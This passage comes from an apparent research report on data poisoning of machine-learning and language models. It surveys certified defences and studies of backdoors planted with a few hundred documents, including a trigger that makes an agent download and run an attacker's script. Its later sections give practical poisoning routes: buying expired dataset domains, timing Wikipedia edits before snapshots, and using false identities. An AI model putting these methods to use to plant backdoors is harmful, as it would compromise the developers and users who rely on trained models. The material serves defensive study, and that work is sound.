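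The vote count also assumes that one changed label can flip a model's vote, which can be far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, 2026) instead calculate how many changed labels each model withstands, then find the fewest changes that would flip enough votes to change the ensemble's prediction. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, ties favour the leader, and each vote takes 60 changed labels to flip. The attacker has to flip three votes, so the ensemble tolerates 179 changed labels, whereas the usual count would give two.

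On CIFAR-10, ten partitions analysed in this way tolerated up to 26.5 per cent more changed labels at the median than 1,000 partitions with the usual count. So splitting the data very finely may be unnecessary if an attacker can change only the labels. The main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, an idealisation that makes the exact calculation possible.

### Voting on text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on the first token, give the winning token to all of them, and then have them vote on the next. Each token's certificate holds only if the earlier tokens haven't changed, so a whole passage is certified against only as many poisoned examples as its least secure token can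 withstand.

Many changes to a text are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on how to begin the reply to a dangerous request, with 12 votes for "Sorry" and eight for "I". If ties go against the attacker, changing three votes from "Sorry" to "I" is enough to make "I" win. Making "Sure" win takes eight changed votes, because if it had only seven, "Sorry" or "I" would still have at least seven.

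Ghitu and Wicker took 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trained each further on its own 100 examples of an assistant using software tools. In the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the ensemble issue a different valid command. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, but a company with enough processors could run them simultaneously.

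The certificates were weaker for preference data, which shows which of two answers a person preferred. Ghitu and Wicker split such a dataset among 20 copies of Qwen1.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. An ordinary vote among the copies certified the first token against one altered example for 92 per cent of prompts, but against nine for only 23 per cent. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised the second figure to 54 per cent. On average, the ordinary vote protected about the first six tokens of an answer against one altered example.

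They also ran a real attack that poisoned about 10 per cent of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates cover. In one case, the attack raised the rate at which a single model mentioned Tesla after a trigger phrase by 49 percentage points, but raised the ensemble's rate by only 6. Voting may therefore help against much more poisoning than the certificates can guarantee. However, each model in the ensemble trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model, which could explain some of the difference.

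### How much poison any defence can tolerate

Levine and Feizi's certificates on CIFAR-10 are small, and a better defence might not improve on them by much. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a limit on every defence. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can reliably get a particular input right, and N the size of the training set. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples and still get that input right. If a task takes 1,000 examples to learn and the defender has 50,000, the limit is of the order of 50. The conjecture doesn't fix the constant factor, so the actual number might be 20 or 200.

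Intuitively, a learner needs at least 1,000 examples to learn the task. If 50 out of 50,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one poisoned example on average, so the defender can't count on finding a clean set large enough to learn from.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several simple settings. In one, the labels of the possible inputs are unrelated, so a learner has to see an input to know its label. With 1,000 possible inputs, this takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. In a dataset of 50,000, each input appears about 50 times, and an attacker who relabels those 50 copies leaves no correct information about that input, however good the defence is. Another proof covers classes whose examples follow normal distributions around different centres. These proofs assume that the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can add and remove examples.

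If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is close to the best possible method. A defender with 50,000 examples can make 50 partitions of 1,000, enough to train a fairly accurate model on each. If 45 models give the right answer and five agree on a wrong one, the vote tolerates 19 or 20 added examples, which is within a small factor of 50. To do much better, the defender has to find a learner that needs fewer examples.

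Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which creates extra training images by altering existing ones. On CIFAR-10, the models then reached about the same accuracy with half as much data, so the defender could use twice as many partitions. This roughly doubled the number of tolerated changes at a similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

Collecting more data increases the number of poisoned examples a defence can tolerate but not the fraction. For a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, the tolerable fraction stays at about 0.1 per cent whether the dataset contains 50,000 examples or 50 million. This agrees with Hanneke and colleagues' results on instance-targeted poisoning.

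*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns that the conjecture might overestimate an attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate, since different inputs may need different poisoned datasets, as in the earlier bank example. Certified accuracy is pessimistic for the same reason. It is calculated as if the attacker could use its whole budget afresh on every test input.

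### Training on random samples

A defender can also train each model on a random sample of the data, a method called *bagging*, and let the models vote. Suppose each model learns from 100 examples drawn at random from 50,000, and the attacker has replaced 50 of them. The chance that a sample contains none of the replaced examples is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5 per cent, so the attacker can influence at most 9.5 per cent of the votes. If the models would have voted 80 to 20 per cent on clean data, the worst result is 70.5 to 29.5. By the same calculation, up to 178 replacements cannot change the prediction.

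These percentages refer to the vote over all possible samples, and nobody can train that many models. The defender trains some of them and estimates the full vote from those, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent, not with certainty. As with the subsampling described earlier, the attacker must not know the samples in advance, a requirement that partition-and-vote does not have.

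#### Adding noise to the samples

Bagging treats a model as compromised if its sample contains any poisoned example, whether that example is a slightly retouched photograph or a fabricated one. If the attacker can make only small changes to each example, the defender can do better by adding random noise to the training data. The noise hides most of the change, so a model trained on the altered example will usually behave as if it had been trained on the original.

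If the attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 examples, about 63 per cent of the samples contain at least one altered example, and bagging alone can't certify an 80-to-20 vote. If the defender also adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and the attacker can move each example by a distance of at most σ/2, the attacker can shift the vote by at most about 15 percentage points, to 65 to 35. This assumes that the clean vote is still 80 to 20, but models trained on noisy data are often less accurate and may agree less.

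Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random samples and noise into a general method. They describe the attacker by four limits:

- the number of training examples it may alter, m
- how far it may change the features of each one, ε_f
- how far it may change the label of each one, ε_l
- how far it may change the test input, ε_te

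The attacker can't add or remove examples. The last limit lets the certificate cover backdoor attacks, and the defender also adds noise to the test input.

The defender's random choices turn any dataset and test input into a probability distribution over noisy samples. A *divergence* measures how much two such distributions differ. Rose and Oprea first bound the divergence that the attacker can cause in a sample with s altered examples, then average over how likely each value of s is. Finally, they check whether any distribution within that divergence of the original could change the winner of the vote. With the simplest divergence, normally distributed noise and no changes to labels, the largest shift in the vote is at most

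Σ P(s) × [2Φ(√(s·ε_f² + ε_te²) / 2σ) − 1]

where the sum runs over every possible s, P(s) is the probability that a sample contains s altered examples, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This formula gives the 15 percentage points in the example above, with ε_te set to zero. A defender who wants a different type of noise only has to replace the part in square brackets. Rose and Oprea also use more refined divergences that give tighter certificates, and their method exactly reproduces several earlier ones as special cases.

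Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. To test backdoor certificates, they let the attacker move each altered digit, as well as the test image, by a distance of at most 1. When the task was to distinguish 1s from 7s, an earlier method that adds noise to the full dataset had essentially no certified accuracy once the attacker could alter more than 0.5 per cent of the examples. Rose and Oprea's method still had over 45 per cent when the attacker could alter 2 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a program that always answered "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50 per cent on this task, because poisoning could not change its answer.

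The benefit of limiting how far each example can change also shrank quickly as the limit rose. On MNIST, the certificates were much larger than those of plain bagging when the limit was 1, but nearly the same when it was 2. Adding noise to the labels helped only on tasks with two classes. A picture can lose some detail and still be recognisable, but the model can learn the right answer only from the label.

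### Differential privacy

Researchers developed *differential privacy* to stop the results of a calculation from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the data. It requires the algorithm to use enough randomness that no single record has much effect on the outcome, which also limits the effect of a poisoned record.

The strength of the guarantee depends on a number that is also called ε, although here it measures privacy instead of distance. If one example changes, the probability of any outcome can change by at most a factor of e^ε. If k examples change, the factors multiply. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in k examples,

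P(outcome from D′) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome from D)

Suppose a spam filter trained with ε = 0.1 has a 10 per cent chance of misclassifying an email, depending on the random choices made in training. After 16 changes to the training data, that chance is at most 0.1 × e^1.6, or about 49.5 per cent, so the right answer is still more likely. A seventeenth change could make the wrong answer more likely. If ε were 1, the guarantee would cover only one change. The bound grows exponentially with the number of changes, which makes it useless against large attacks. Even with ε = 0.1, 100 changes multiply it by about 22,000.

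To train a neural network this way, developers usually cap each example's influence on every update and add random noise to the update. They generally use a relaxed definition, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality to allow rare outcomes that break the rule. This extra term also grows with k. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which tends to reduce accuracy.

To certify one prediction, a defender must know how likely each answer is, and may have to train the model many times to estimate this. Bounding the average error takes less computation. If the expected error of one training run is 2 per cent on clean data, training with ε = 0.1 ensures that ten changes to the data can raise it to at most 2 × e^1, or about 5.4 per cent. Rose and Oprea trace this use of differential privacy to Ma and colleagues in 2019, and describe later work that extends it to individual predictions.

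The guarantee requires private randomness, so the attacker may know the algorithm and every training example but not the random numbers.

### Following the attacker through an ordinary training run

A defender can leave the training method unchanged and calculate how far an attacker could push the model's parameters. Suppose each step moves a parameter by a tenth of the average of ten numbers, one from each example in the current batch, and each number lies between −1 and 1. An attacker who controls one of the examples can change the average by at most 0.2, so after one step the parameter is within 0.02 of the value it would have had without the attack.

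At the next step, the numbers from the nine honest examples depend on the parameter, so they are uncertain too, and the range widens. The defender repeats this until training ends and gets a range for every parameter. If every model within those ranges gives the same answer on a test input, that answer is certified. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues used this approach in 2024.

The ranges tend to grow much faster than the attacker's real influence. For example, if a parameter w is between 0 and 1, then w − w is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two w's separately gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors build up at every step. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless after a few steps, especially when there are more than two classes, and that researchers had tested the method only on small networks.

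#### Finding the exact worst case

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this looseness by putting the attack, the whole training run and the test into one optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables can't exceed the budget. Further equations describe how each training step changes the parameters. A solver then looks for the permitted alterations that cause the most errors on the test data.

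Every solution the solver finds is an actual attack, which shows that the attacker can do at least that much damage. The solver also calculates an upper bound on the damage any permitted attack could do, and gradually lowers it. When this bound equals the damage done by the worst attack found, the defender has a proof that no permitted attack can do more. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the possible damage.

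The method assumes what Sosnin and colleagues call a white-box adversary with constrained influence, who knows everything about the data and the training but can make only the permitted changes. Each altered example replaces the original, and the initial parameters and the order of the examples are fixed. The certificate therefore holds for only one random seed, and a defender who retrains with another seed needs a new certificate.

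The calculation is currently practical only for tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested it on models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples, with a one-hour limit per problem. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. With more flipped labels, it ran out of time and gave only an upper bound. The older method of tracking ranges certified no test predictions in any of these experiments.

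Even at this scale, the exact solutions show what the most damaging attacks look like. For a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, the worst permitted change to 50 of the 320 target values made the training error swing up and down instead of settling. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that such examples could help researchers find where the faster methods lose precision.

### Which method to use

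| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition-and-vote | Certain, for any content in the altered examples | Each model sees little data, and all of them must run for every prediction | Further training of language models with up to four billion parameters |
| Random samples and noise | Holds with a stated confidence; can use limits on the size of each change and cover altered test inputs | Thousands of models, and less accurate ones if the noise is strong | Small image classifiers |
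| Differential privacy | Limits the change in probabilities; weakens exponentially with the number of changes | Noise in training lowers accuracy | Can apply to a single large model, but protects against few changes |
| Tracked ranges | Certain, for one random seed | Little extra training cost, but often very loose | Small networks |
| Exact optimisation | Certain and as tight as possible, for one random seed | Computing time grows very quickly | Linear models with a few hundred examples |

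Partition-and-vote is the natural choice for a defender who wants to protect against arbitrary poisoned examples and has the compute to run many models. Adding noise is worthwhile only when the defender has good reason to think the attacker can't change each example by much. The methods that track a single training run don't need an ensemble, but none yet gives useful certificates for a model of practical size.

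The largest certified model found for this report is Qwen1.5-4B, in Ghitu and Wicker's experiment with 20 partitions. The certificate covers only the preference data used at the end of training. All 20 copies started from the same pretrained model, so an attacker who had poisoned the pretraining text could have influenced every vote. To extend the certificate to that text, a developer would have to pretrain many separate models, each on a fraction of the data, and run them all for every token. Without such a certificate, developers have to judge the risk from experiments, and in some of these about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

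## How many poisoned examples does an attack on a language model need?

A defender can state a corruption budget as a number of examples or as a fraction of the dataset. The two are interchangeable for a dataset of fixed size, since 250 documents out of a million is 0.025 per cent, but they differ when the dataset grows. Collecting a hundred times as much text forces the attacker to plant a hundred times as much if the attack needs a fixed fraction of the dataset, but gives no protection if it needs a fixed number of examples.

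Early experiments on language models mostly set the amount of poisoned text as a fraction of the training data. Some of them poisoned *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The attacker typically controlled 0.1 per cent of that text. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack needs that much.

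### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

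The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the *perplexity* of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly degraded.

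With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model was the least affected, whereas the 13-billion-parameter model should have been if clean text diluted the poison. With 500 poisoned documents, the attack had similar effects on all four model sizes, and with 100 it failed on all of them.

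Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a diluting effect from the additional clean text. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out because they change the amount of clean text without changing the model. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at every dataset size, though the sizes covered only a fourfold range.

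A second experiment used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from different points in its training. Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point with data that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned fraction from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they put many poisoned examples in the same training step, the attack needed more of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

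### Fine-tuning

Developers usually train a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, a step called fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a request ended with a trigger. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether they trained the model on 1,000 examples in total or 100,000.

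The result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. To make it switch to German at least 80 per cent of the time, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these runs in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Under that formula, an attacker would need only about five more examples for the hundredfold increase in data, although other formulas would fit the same range about as well.

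The developer's training settings mattered more. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

No single number applies to every attack, even if the number doesn't depend much on the amount of clean data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the training data, but their more elaborate backdoor never worked with fewer than 750. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion, though some of those results come from a single run.

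Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B answer in German when the user's name is Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding clean examples made the backdoor work. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, the attack worked best when 30 per cent were poisoned, producing German answers 58.7 per cent of the time, and it failed when all of them were poisoned. The number of poisoned examples therefore doesn't determine by itself whether an attack succeeds, at least when the poisoned fraction is this large.

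### Harder behaviours and later training

Making a model write gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. Anthropic, the AI company that employs some of the researchers, says in its announcement of the 250-document result that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Earlier work found such behaviour harder to plant. No one appears to have published a similar pretraining experiment above 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger.

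The pretrained models in the main experiment also hadn't gone through *post-training*, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia model a simplified version of post-training, the backdoor almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English were enough to weaken the backdoor considerably. The test favoured the defender, because this behaviour is nearly the opposite of what the attacker wanted. A real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

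In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, but presented it as fact that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a certain command, which downloads and runs a script the attacker controls.

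The backdoor survived all of post-training. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the prompts that contained such a path. The figures for the smaller agents were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. A trigger made of rare symbols was much less effective, at 10.5 per cent for the largest agent.

A budget of 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens here, over 200 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the attack on the largest model occasionally succeeded at 0.0005 per cent, which is 500,000 tokens. A small number of documents may therefore be enough to cause harmful behaviour too, if the attacker accepts occasional success. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the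 training data. It does suggest that larger models are easier to poison when the number and share are both fixed.

### Changing a model's preferences through public comments

An attacker may want to change a model's answers to all users, without needing a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts comments on public web pages, hoping that developers will collect them as training data. The comments praise one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

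Graf and colleagues pretrained five models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoned questions and answers made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The researchers checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so a little over half the time. The researchers repeated the test after *instruction tuning*, which trains the model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers.

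The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, for three of the five sizes.

| Parameters | Poisoned share | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 260 million | 0.1% | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

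At the highest rate, about 40 per cent of the effect survived instruction tuning in the smallest model, compared with under 15 per cent in the two largest. At the lower rates, the surviving share also fell, from about 60 per cent to 20.

Because Graf and colleagues fixed the fraction of poisoned tokens, their larger models trained on more of them. At 0.001 per cent, the smallest model trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000, which may be why the effect after pretraining grew with size. Comparing models that trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens supports this. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 at a rate of 0.01 per cent, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at 0.001 per cent, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. Other pairs match less closely. A 150-million-parameter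 model shifted by 16.0 points after 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model shifted by 11.2 after 520,000. But the number of poisoned tokens still predicts the effect much better than the fraction does.

After instruction tuning, these results show the opposite trend from those of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor survived better in larger models. The two studies used different attacks, and their model sizes barely overlap. One possible reason for the difference is that clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor, while a general preference between companies affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning can change. Neither group tested this explanation.

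Graf and colleagues also estimate that an attacker who tries to comment on a random web page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of getting the comment into a training set. The attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 comments. But the figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, and the comments average fewer than 40 words. The 250 comments would contain about 3 per cent as much text as the 250 documents, so the attack may need many more comments.

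### Damage to ordinary performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study a different kind of harm. They ask how much worse a poisoned model becomes at predicting clean text. Let Δ be the relative increase in its perplexity on such text, and ε the poisoned fraction of the training data. In their pretraining runs, Δ roughly follows a power law,

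Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where the exponent a is usually not a whole number and changes with the model's size and the length of training.

There is a simple argument that a should be 2. If the training objective varies smoothly with ε, a small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of its error, where the slope is close to zero, so a small move raises the error by an amount proportional to ε². Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

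To explain the other exponents, Halder and colleagues analyse a simplified learner that fits a linear rule to data with occasional very large values. The chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme values are more common when q is smaller. The learner shrinks values above a threshold τ. A high threshold keeps the information in rare clean examples but gives poisoned ones more influence, and the best threshold depends on the amount of data per parameter.

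- If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, each parameter depends on a handful of clean examples, and a single poisoned one can outweigh them. The damage has the form Kτ^(−q) + Cετ². With the best threshold, it is of order ε^(q/(q+2)).
- If examples far outnumber parameters, each parameter depends on many clean examples, which dilute the poison. The damage is then proportional to (Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)², where A and B are constants. With the best threshold, it is of order ε^(2−2/q).

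For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Reducing the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 10 with an exponent of 1/2, and by a factor of 100 with an exponent of 1. These results are exact only for the simplified learner, and Halder and colleagues leave open whether language models satisfy the assumptions needed to extend them.

In both regimes the damage vanishes as ε approaches zero, so 250 documents would do less harm as the dataset grew. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because a backdoor can work without affecting average performance. Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether any backdoor worked, and they used larger poisoned fractions than studies of targeted attacks do. But their first regime resembles the earlier "zqxv" backdoor in that few or no clean examples compete with the poisoned ones.

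### Guarantees in fractions and in counts

Suppose a theorem limits a model's average error to a fixed multiple of the poisoned fraction of its training data. Each clean document the developer adds lowers that limit. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the limit would have fallen by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the backdoor worked at least as well in the largest. The theorem could therefore be correct and still not protect someone whose input contains the trigger. Manoj and Blum had already predicted from theory that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor doesn't depend on the number of clean ones.

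A certificate for an individual prediction does cover inputs with a trigger, and most methods state the certificate as a count of tolerated changes. To protect against the 250-document attack, it would have to tolerate at least 250 added documents. The votes in the previous section tolerated up to 509 changes on handwritten digits but only 9 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Ghitu and Wicker's language models tolerated 248 in the median tool-use case, but only about 9 on preference data.

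The tolerance of 248 applies to fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuning attacks are a better comparison than the 250 figure, even though the two numbers are very close. It is well above the 50 to 90 examples that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo and well below the 750 that weren't enough for SilentCall's backdoor. Differential privacy also gives its guarantee as a count. To cover 250 changes instead of 16 in the earlier spam filter example, the defender would have to lower the privacy setting ε from 0.1 to about 0.006, which means adding far more noise.

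None of these certificates covers a language model's pretraining data, which the 250-document attack poisons. Partition-and-vote could cover it in principle, but the defender would need at least about 500 models to tolerate 250 added documents. Splitting 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each 520 million, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters. With 15 trillion tokens, each model would get 30 billion, enough for 1.5 billion parameters.

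More data helps a defender who uses voting if the attacker can plant only a fixed number of documents, but not if the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data. The lethal dose conjecture implies the same for the best possible defence. Which assumption is realistic depends on what limits the attacker. Someone who writes web pages by hand can produce about the same number however much text a developer collects. But someone who owns one in every 100,000 websites, or has infiltrated a similar share of a company's data contractors, supplies more poison as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset also gives attackers more places to plant documents.

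A count also needs a unit that the attacker can't inflate. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make the page longer. If the developer cuts the page into many training examples, that one page could become hundreds of poisoned examples, each in a different partition. To prevent this, the defender could set the budget in pages or websites and keep everything from the same source in one partition.

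## How can a limit on training data tampering be enforced?

A certificate that tolerates 250 poisoned pages is little use if an attacker can plant 10,000. To hold an attacker to a corruption budget, the defender needs a point that all training data has to pass through, a unit it can count there, and a cap on how many units any one party can supply. If the cap is q and the attacker controls k parties, the corruption budget is

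n = q × k

Suppose a company pays 200 people to label photographs. Every label arrives at the company's own server, which accepts at most 500 from each person. If at most two labellers are dishonest, the attacker can corrupt at most 1,000 of the 100,000 labels. The server guarantees the limit per person, q, even if the attacker knows exactly how the cap works. The company can only estimate the number of dishonest labellers, k, for example from how carefully it hires.

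A limit is harder to enforce when a developer collects data from the web. The developer's own software processes the pages, but a page can be any length, and nobody keeps a complete list of which websites belong to the same person.

### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an outsider could get harmful examples into ten popular image datasets. The publishers of these datasets release lists of web addresses, usually with captions, rather than the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the images later. If a domain on the list has since expired, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers call this *split-view poisoning*, because the user sees something different from what the publisher saw.

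Expired domains are common, especially in older datasets. In August 2022 they hosted 0.71 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million, and 6.48 per cent of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, for less than $60 a year. The attacker needs no inside information, since the list of addresses is public.

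The attacker can't change the captions, but it can look for expired domains that hosted images with captions that suit its purpose. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, on domains that cost no more than $1,000 altogether. A model trained on the altered copy gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60 per cent of the time.

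To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets and found none.

### What a hash guarantees

Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers add a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The user's software hashes each image it downloads and discards any whose hash differs from the published one.

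A matching hash shows only that the image is the one the curator hashed. If an attacker's picture was already on the site when the curator collected it, the hash will match and the user will keep the picture. The curator also has to calculate the hash at the moment of collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000, so hashes calculated that day could have matched the attacker's files instead of the originals.

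When images are checked against hashes, someone who buys a listed domain can still delete examples by changing its images, which makes the user discard them, but can't replace them with others. This is a much tighter limit on what the attacker can do.

The check also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their files. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore have discarded 62 per cent of the available images. A "perceptual" hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

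When a later version of the paper appeared, six datasets had added SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of the larger LAION-5B. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes. Hashes help only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two datasets of faces, already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them. Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they logged.

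### Editing an encyclopedia at the right moment

Some datasets contain copies of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers revert half of all vandalism within about five minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present when they were taken. An attacker who knows when Wikipedia will copy an article can insert text just before then. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*.

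English Wikipedia began its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order, at nearly the same speed each time. The researchers could use the public record of edits to predict when a snapshot would reach most articles, to within about 30 minutes. About a third of reverted edits stay up for more than an hour. Combining these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into a snapshot's copies of 6.5 per cent of articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on suspicious addresses would probably stop an attack on that scale.

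Wikipedia could make its snapshot by copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so a single harmful edit would have about a 10 per cent chance of being present when its article was copied. A more thorough fix is to take the snapshot, wait a day, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators have made since. This would remove about 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent after a five-minute wait.

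Both fixes rely on a moderator noticing the edit, which is less likely for rarely visited articles or for subtle changes that look correct to people. Random ordering also gives less protection if the attacker can use new accounts to restore an edit each time a moderator removes it.

### False identities

In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many false identities to get around a limit on each identity. In the formula n = q × k, the cap fixes q, but the attacker can make k as large as it likes if accounts are free. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in several attempts to retrain Gmail's spam filter, which learned continuously from new messages. A limit of ten training examples per sender would have done little to stop an attacker who could invent senders.

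A defender can keep k down by checking identities, charging for accounts, or counting something that is already scarce, such as registered domains.

If contributors must prove their identity, an attacker needs real people, stolen identity documents or hijacked accounts. Identity checks probably give the tightest limit, but they shut out honest contributors who can't or won't identify themselves, and the defender must trust whoever does the checking.

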